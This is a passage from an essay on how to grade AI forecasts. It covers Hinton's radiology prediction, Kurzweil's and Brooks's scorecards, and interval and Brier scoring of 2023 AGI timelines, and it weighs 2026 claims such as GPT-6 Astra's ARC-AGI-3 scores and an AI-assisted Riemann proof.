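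A system could also beat radiologists without making them redundant. Assodigitale describes a hypothetical case from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, in which AI finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan and radiologists find 90%. If their misses are independent, together they would find 99.5%.

A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed judging Hinton's ten-year date by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained physician. Hinton's prediction fails that test, but it would come much closer to passing an easier one, such as whether deep learning could match general radiologists on a few common kinds of image.

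In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In 2016 he told hospitals to stop training radiologists because there were already plenty, which was advice about jobs, though he may well have had only images in mind. A prediction about direction alone can never be proved wrong, because it has no deadline.

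This failed prediction matters for his AGI range because Hinton has often said that nobody can see more than about five years ahead, and here he was wrong about the next five years, in his own field, on something he found obvious. That prediction was too early, whereas in 2023 he decided that his AGI dates had been too late, so readers can't correct his forecasts by assuming he always errs in the same direction.

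### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions about 2009. In a 2010 essay he graded 147 of them, rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His score is 86% if the first two groups count as correct and 78% if only the first does.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions, which he had scored himself at 86%. They found the predictions surprisingly good but his self-assessment very inaccurate, which made them doubt his later predictions. Both findings can be true, because a score well below 86% would still be impressive for forecasts made ten years ahead.

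A forecaster and a stranger can grade the same prediction differently without either being dishonest. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1999 that people would "routinely wear computers" by 2009. By then, many people carried phones that could do much of what a desktop computer had done ten years earlier. The forecaster remembers having small personal devices in mind and marks the prediction correct. The stranger has only the wording and marks it wrong, because people carried the phones rather than wore them. Each vague word gives the forecaster another choice of readings, and he will usually prefer the one that makes him right.

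Even an honest score of this kind is limited evidence for Kurzweil's AGI date. Many of his predictions followed from one trend, that computers would get smaller and cheaper, so his many successes may amount to only a few independent ones. Credentials are no better a guide to accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, should have been far more reliable than their critic Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field, but he turned out to be right and they were wildly wrong.

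### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks has made his own predictions unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of them about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He uses three labels:

- NET ("no earlier than") 2030 means that the event will not happen before 2030.
- BY 2030 means that it will have happened by then.
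- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, when he would be 95.

Brooks has not altered his predictions or their dates. He records what happened in a separate column and colour-codes each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

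Brooks expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction in 2023, but admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the year. A stricter grader could object that language models don't count because they are deep learning.

The list has more than three times as many NET ("no earlier than") dates as BY dates, and a NET prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted people on Mars no earlier than 2032. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he calls that wildly optimistic but expects to mark it as "not wrong" when 2032 arrives. A NET prediction fails only if the event happens early, which would show that the forecaster was too pessimistic. Excessive optimism shows up only in missed BY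 dates, such as Brooks's failed prediction that space companies would be flying tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026.

The wording of Brooks's predictions has mattered most for driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up points, even in a limited area, before 2032. Waymo already appears to offer such a service. Brooks replies that its taxis still need human help, and he has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but fall short of what companies promised. His reply has some merit, because during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to check whether they could cross at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

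But his original prediction did not rule out remote help. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's towards a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He expects that prediction to be right whether or not they count. If he also counted them towards the 2032 prediction, it would probably be wrong.

In that post he also settled seven predictions early, which left 19 open. His newer predictions, for the ten years to 2036, are harder to grade. He predicts, for example, that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", but "pathetic" can't be measured.

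### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers also ask about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 article for Asterisk magazine, the writer Scott Alexander checked the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys against what had happened.

The 2016 group did well. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later or were overdue. The group expected AI to write a good history essay in 2023, and he graded that forecast as exactly right. Only one milestone, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% interval, because AI had still not done it.

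The 2022 group did much worse on the same questions from AI Impacts. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the group's 90% intervals. Three of them had happened before the survey, including winning at poker, which the group expected in 2027 but a program had achieved in 2019. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

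However, no milestone could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024. The evidence against the group's forecasts is how many milestones came so early.

The 2016 score is also less balanced than it looks. Alexander lists two milestones as achieved for the 2016 survey but as unachieved for the 2022 survey: transcribing accented speech as well as a person can, and building a 3D model of a scene from video. Without those two, only four milestones came early. By the dates in his table, eight were late rather than six, though three of the eight happened within a year of the forecast. On that count, the 2016 group was somewhat too optimistic.

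The errors also varied by type of task. The 2016 group's dates were mostly too late for language and programming tasks, such as answering open-ended questions and writing simple Python code. The overdue milestones were mostly games and physical work, including StarCraft and laundry. Averaging the early and late answers hides this difference. A forecaster who pictures AGI as a good conversationalist will err in a different direction from one who pictures a household robot.

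Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded suitably hard but not impossible, whatever year it was. The tables support this, since 15 of the 32 medians in 2016 were exactly ten years ahead, and 16 of the 32 in 2022 were exactly five years ahead. His six early milestones from the 2016 survey were all among those 15, and the other nine are due in 2026. But over the six years between surveys, the typical date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if respondents had always given the same number of years.

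People who forecast as a hobby have done better than chance on AI, but not as well as on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores its users. The analysis measured how far users' forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies. Their advantage was 1.25 on all questions and 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander describes the AI figure as about half the overall one, but it is 70%. The AI questions may just have been harder.

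The Metaculus date for general AI moved sharply earlier around April 2022, when Google published results from PaLM, a large language model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it. Metaculus forecasters therefore reacted to the progress of language models about a year before Hinton and Bengio announced their new dates. But they had also cut about 20 years from their forecast after GPT-3 and then added 15 back for no clear reason.

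### Who grades, and against what test

Brooks can't move his dates because his text is fixed, but he can still decide afterwards what "driverless" meant. Kurzweil could also reinterpret his predictions when he graded them, and Hinton did so in 2025 when he explained what he had meant in 2016. Outside graders don't have an author's motive to be generous, but they can misread a spreadsheet or grade the same event in two ways.

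A test written in advance helps with both problems. In 2016 Hinton could have predicted that by the end of 2021 a single system would read every scan taken at a large hospital in one month and make fewer serious errors than the hospital's radiologists. Hospitals hiring more radiologists would not have made that prediction wrong, and he could not have narrowed it later.

People who interpret old predictions can also introduce bias. When Armstrong released his data in *AI timeline prediction data*, he invited readers to estimate the median dates themselves from a copy without his estimates, and told them to choose their criteria first. Armstrong and Sotala also suggested judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. This would be useful for Turing laureates' predictions too, because a grader who knows that Hinton made a vague prediction may be tempted to choose the interpretation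 that makes it seem wise.

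## How the 2023 statements can be scored and where they stand in late 2026

Bengio attached a confidence level to his August 2023 range, so anyone can already calculate its score for any arrival date. Most of the other 2023 statements lack at least one number needed to score them.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Researchers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better, but most recent work favours lower, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Lower is better for both rules used here.

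### The interval score

The interval score grades a range. It is the width of the range in years, plus a penalty for each year by which the event misses it. The penalty per year is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range. At 90% coverage that is 2/0.1, or 20 points:

score = width of the range + 20 × years missed

Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years is 15 years wide, so he scores 15 if human-level AI arrives within it, for example 8 years after his essay. If it takes 4 years, he misses by one year and scores 35. If it takes 30 years, he misses by ten and scores 215.

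The table also includes two older ranges that he and Hinton recalled in 2023. Neither gave a confidence level for his old range, so the 90% is an assumption.

| Range, at 90% coverage | Score if AI arrives after 4 years | After 8 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 years (Bengio, August 2023) | 35 | 15 | 215 |
| 20 to 100 years (Bengio's earlier view) | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 30 to 50 years (Hinton's earlier view) | 540 | 460 | 20 |

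Bengio's new range beats Hinton's old one for any arrival within about 25 years of August 2023, and loses to it after that.

With a multiplier of 20, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest range. Suppose Bengio considers moving the end of his range from 20 years to 21. The extra year adds one penalty point whatever happens, but removes 20 if human-level AI takes more than 21 years. If he gives such a late arrival a 5% chance, the expected reduction is one point, which only cancels the point he added. If he actually believes the chance is 10%, the expected reduction is two points, so he should widen the range. The same reasoning applies at the near end, so his best range leaves exactly 5% on each side.

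In June 2023 Bengio gave the same range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, but with 95% coverage. Each year outside the range then adds 40 points to his score, so an arrival after 30 years scores 415. If the event falls inside the range, he scores 15 at either coverage. Claiming 95% can therefore worsen his score but never improve it, and anyone free to choose a coverage would choose a low one. Because of this, scores at different coverages can't be compared, and whoever asks the question has to set the coverage.

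Epidemiologists have used the interval score on forecasts of Ebola and Covid-19. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends a weighted version that combines the scores of several ranges, so that the result reflects the shape of a forecast as well as its two ends. Epidemic forecasters face a new outcome every week, so luck averages out in their scores, but AGI will arrive at most once.

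The result can also depend on the scale used for scoring. If AGI takes 25 years, Bengio's new range and Hinton's old one both miss by five years, and Bengio's wins by 115 to 120 (lower is better) because it is narrower. The logarithmic scale that a lognormal curve uses compares ratios instead. Bengio's range then has the larger miss, because 25 is a quarter more than 20 and 30 is only a fifth more than 25, so Hinton's old range wins by 4.2 to 5.8. Both scales are reasonable, so scorers should choose one before they know the answer.

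And if AGI never arrives, there is no final score. Bengio's total would simply rise by 20 points a year from August 2043 onwards.

### The Brier score

The Brier score suits forecasts that give the probability of an event by a fixed date, and it works even if the event never happens. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened by that date and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a fully confident wrong one.

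The Brier score is also proper, which means that forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 25% chance expects to score 0.19 by saying 25%. If they say 0% to sound sober, or 50% to sound open-minded, they expect to score 0.25.

Bengio gave a range of dates rather than a probability for a fixed date. A lognormal curve with 5% of its probability below his range and 5% above it gives a 7% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 and a 24% chance by the end of 2030.

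| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, by the end of 2028 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bengio, by the end of 2028 (implied) | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Sutton, by the end of 2030 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Bengio, by the end of 2030 (implied) | 24% | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Legg's best-known forecast will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2028, so its score won't show whether he forecast well. His other probabilities are more informative. In 2011 he put 90% on AGI by 2050, which will score 0.01 if AGI arrives by then and 0.81 if it doesn't.

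In 2015, Sutton gave a 25% chance for 2030. Bengio reached about the same estimate in 2023, after what felt to him like a radical change of mind, so their scores for 2030 will be almost identical. The 2028 date will separate Bengio's score from Legg's much better, although they forecast slightly different events.

### Statements without a score

Hinton's tweet of "5 to 20 years" can't be given a single score because he didn't state the probability that the range was right. If AI smarter than people takes 30 years, his interval score, where lower is better, would be 55 at a probability of 50% and 215 at 90%. Either probability is a fair reading of his statement that he had little confidence in the range.

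A forecast hedged with "maybe" is even harder to score than a date range with no stated probability. Hassabis said that AGI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". He would look right if AGI arrived in 2031, but its arrival in 2060 wouldn't prove him wrong. Hinton's refusal to rule out five years can't be proven wrong either, since a person can decline to rule out something with a 1% chance or a 40% chance.

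Hinton's October 2023 remark about reasoning has a date but no clear probability. In the CBS News transcript *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he says that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". CBS News summarized this as "a good chance" that it "may be able to". If "may well" means 50%, his Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens. If it means 80%, his score will be 0.04 if the prediction comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't.

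LeCun took a bigger risk when he said in December 2023 that AGI was "clearly not" coming in the next five years. "Clearly not" must mean a probability near zero. If we take it to mean 5%, he scores 0.0025 if he is right and 0.90 if he is wrong. The forecast can be scored by the end of 2028 if people agree on what counts as AGI.

### When the statements fall due

| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
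| May 2026 | Hassabis's "very general systems", counting "the next few years" as three |
| May 2028 | Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years begins |
| August 2028 | Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years begins |
| October 2028 | Hinton's claim about reasoning |
| December 2028 | LeCun's five years without AGI end; Legg's 50% date |
| December 2029 | End of the year Kurzweil named |
| December 2030 | Sutton's 25% date |
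| May 2033 | Hassabis's decade ends |
| May 2043 | Hinton's range ends |
| August 2043 | Bengio's range ends |

Until the middle of 2028, Hinton's and Bengio's ranges can fail only if AGI arrives early. In 2026 the two forecasts are holding up only in the sense that AGI isn't here yet, which almost everybody predicted, including Brooks, who expected to wait until 2300. Bengio's own curve put the chance of human-level AI by December 2026 below 1%, so its absence is very weak evidence about whether he was right.

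The penalty for an early arrival is also shrinking. Bengio would have scored 115 if human-level AI had appeared the day after his essay, but an arrival in December 2026 would give him about 48. The penalty for a late arrival still has no upper limit.

The months from May to December 2028 will be much more informative, because five of the dates fall in that period. If there is still no AGI by the end of 2028, LeCun will be right and Legg will have to move his date, but Hinton's and Bengio's forecasts will not have been contradicted.

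### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both claimed that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI had just released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

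If they were right, Hinton and Bengio were too cautious in 2023. Astra came out a little over three years after Bengio's essay and almost two years before his range begins, so Bengio would score about 54. LeCun would be clearly wrong. Hassabis would have the best forecast of the four, since "just a few years" describes September 2026 well.

The main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. OpenAI said that Astra scored 99.9%.

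ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, confirms that score but gives another one as well. The two come from different harnesses, a harness being the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and use:

- With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra had to decide for itself which notes to carry from one step to the next. It scored 62.7%.
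- With an adapter built on OpenAI's own features, Astra kept its hidden reasoning between steps and compressed long histories automatically. It scored 99.9%.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning set to none, so the standard harness mainly lacked a good way for it to retain earlier conclusions.

People disagree about which of the two scores should count towards AGI. A person playing the games remembers their earlier thoughts, so it seems harsh to deny Astra the same. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and only the standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, which published it, had set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6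 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like jump is smaller but still enormous.

The advantage wasn't unique to OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. If a good harness alone can do that, "which model is AGI" may be the wrong question for a forecast, because a test has to specify the whole system, including the harness.

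ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. Running in the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which designed the test and had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Even so, ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are a narrow sample of such skills, with fixed rules and definite goals that most of life lacks. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

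Astra's results on other tests were uneven. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. It also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in the same few days, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

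The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it made something up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise. That is probably true, but that much noise could change how a forecast with a 95% threshold is scored, and the company selling the model shouldn't be the one to measure its performance.

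### Tests that could settle the matter

The AGI Society says that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and lists more than a dozen proposals. They include the Turing test and the "coffee test", named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. By Bengio's account, language models were in effect passing the Turing test by 2023, but robots have not passed the coffee test.

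Metaculus has two questions on AGI that differ in a similar way. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on the math section of an American college-entrance exam and learn an old video game. The harder one adds, among other things, a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and assembling a model car from written instructions. A chatbot with no body could meet the easier criteria years before any system meets the harder ones.

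DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, which Legg co-wrote in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a scale. It rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. A "competent" general system matches a median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one matches the top tenth. The framework placed the chatbots of 2023 at "emerging", one level below competent. The scale makes progress visible, but forecasters still have to name the level they are predicting.

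The definition that Bengio co-wrote in 2025 produces a percentage. It divides human intelligence into ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, weights each at 10%, and compares a system with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The total is easy to track from year to year, but a system could score 90% and still forget everything it learned on the job, and many people would hesitate to call that AGI. Forecasters using this definition would do better to require a minimum score for each ability.

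Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed, before anyone had the results, that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The same system has to complete all eight, because eight successes by eight specialised systems would prove little.

A vote by a panel of experts would avoid the need to write a test. But the result would depend on who sat on the panel, and members could apply different definitions of AGI, which is how the argument over Astra began. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped since. A panel voting in 2035 might define AGI differently than a panel would have in 2023.

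The choice of test could make Bengio wrong in either direction. Suppose a system passes a test of purely computer-based work in August 2027, but no robot passes the coffee test until August 2045. He scores 35 by the computer test, because the pass comes a year before his range begins, and 55 by the coffee test, because the pass comes two years after it ends. Any pass date between August 2028 and August 2043 would count as a hit. His own definition, which covers most cognitive tasks, is closer to the computer test.

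By that kind of standard, AI in late 2026 looks close to AGI. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, counts a system as AGI if it matches the majority of human experts in most of the thinking work that people do on computers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concluded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. He had given it a small keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked it to turn the keyboard into a games console. Fable read the code of the apps that controlled the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games. He thought the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

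Mollick acknowledged that his definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. It is also one user's judgment of a model he had tried before its launch, rather than a test that others could repeat.

### The claims that can already be judged

Hassabis predicted "very capable, very general systems" within the next few years in May 2023, as Bove reported. On any ordinary reading, that has come true. A model that writes software, operates a computer, plays unfamiliar games and does advanced mathematics is very general, even if it isn't AGI. But he deserves only modest credit, because GPT-4 could already write code, pass exams and summarise legal documents when he spoke. He also didn't specify how capable or general the systems had to be for his prediction to count as correct.

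Hinton's claim about reasoning was bolder, and its deadline is nearly two years away. The strongest evidence for it came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

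The proof is almost certainly correct. Alpöge wrote it as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and developers who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a subtly easier one, and several separate checkers accepted the proof itself. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, which the certificate doesn't cover.

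It is harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. The certificate doesn't address this, so the evidence is Alpöge's own account. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He said it often "outpaced" him. He may have had a reason to credit Claude, since he works for the company that makes it, and that company floated on the stock market the same week. But he was also playing down his own part in a famous discovery, which mathematicians don't usually do.

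If his account is accurate, AI can already out-reason most specialists on at least one very hard problem. Hinton spoke of reasoning "better than us" in general, so one proof, produced under a mathematician's direction, doesn't settle whether he was right. But it does make Hinton's October 2028 date look reasonable for mathematics, and possibly too late.

LeCun wasn't persuaded by Elon Musk's announcement that this amounted to superintelligence. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he noted that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere and that no robot could match an eight-year-old. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he wrote. One reader replied that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has had 17 years of training first. This somewhat weakens LeCun's comparison of learning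 speeds, but it doesn't affect his observation that the robots don't exist.

Hinton gave no test for his claim, so in October 2028 both sides will be able to think they were right. Someone who pictures a mathematician will say that AI reasons better than people, while someone who pictures a child in a kitchen may disagree.

The Riemann proof also made it harder to score a question that had looked unambiguous. In the 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, some experts had answered 81% and others 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof counts, an answer of 81% scores 0.04 and an answer of 30% scores 0.49. But Alpöge and Claude found the proof together, and nobody had specified how much help a person could give. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president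 told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", International Business Times reports.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts by people inside or close to the AI industry now fall near or before the start of the 2023 ranges. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of two to three years runs from October 2028 to October 2029, close to the start of Hinton's range. The same month, Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV. That would be April 2028 at the latest, so he was allowing for AGI before Hinton's or Bengio's range begins.

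Two older industry forecasts will soon reach their deadlines. Amodei's January 2025 forecast runs to the end of 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Altman said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In late 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but there is no test to settle whether he was wrong.

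The experts in Gizmodo's headline belong to a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to follow AI over several years. It includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel gave "rapid progress" by 2030 a 23% chance. One panelist argued that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and another argued that AI would run into bottlenecks that nobody would notice until everything around them had sped up.

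That 23% is less sceptical than the headline suggests. Gizmodo describes rapid progress as AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. Bengio's 2023 range implied a 24% chance that AI would reach a much easier milestone by the end of 2030, equalling people at most cognitive tasks. The panel gave the harder outcome about the same probability, so its members would presumably have given a higher one for Bengio's milestone. The average expert in 2025 may therefore have thought human-level AI by 2030 more likely than Bengio did when he warned the Senate.

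They also had reason to suspect that their forecasts were too late. In a 2022 study by the same institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Gizmodo notes that a Google system did so in July 2025. This is only one question, and language models have improved fastest in mathematics, so the experts' five-year error is a poor guide to when AI will manage physical tasks, such as a robot making coffee.

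The panel answered before Astra and the Riemann proof, so the 23% is best treated as a figure from late 2025. Asking the same people the same question again would show how much the events of 2026 changed their answers.

### Hinton's tweet, rewritten

In May 2023 Hinton forecast 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Scoring this forecast requires a test, two dates and two probabilities, which the following version supplies. Its numbers other than the 5 and the 20 are invented, and Hinton might not accept any of the invented ones.

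> On 3 May 2023, I give a 10% chance that an AI system will pass this test by 3 May 2028, and a 70% chance that one will pass it by 3 May 2043. Each year, an independent institute will draw 200 tasks that people do at a computer from a published list of occupations, and keep them secret until the day of the test. Five experienced workers and the system will each do every task, and the system will use only the tools and settings that its developer sells to the public. Judges who do not know who did the work will rank the results. The system passes if it beats the median worker on at least 180 tasks. My forecast stands whatever governments or companies decide to do.

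The test leaves out the motor control that Hinton required in 2017, because the person who questioned him on Twitter asked only about AI smarter than people. It specifies the whole system, which prevents a dispute like the one over Astra's two harnesses. The last sentence covers the possibility that regulation delays AI, which Bengio's forecast did not address.

The probabilities put 60% on Hinton's range, 10% on an earlier date and 30% on later or never. The 60% is modest because his confidence was modest. The Brier score suits this version better than the interval score, which assumes equal probabilities on either side of a range. If a system first passes in 2035, Hinton scores 0.01 for the 2028 date and 0.09 for the 2043 date. If one first passes in 2027, he scores 0.81 and 0.09. If none has passed by May 2043, he scores 0.01 and 0.49.
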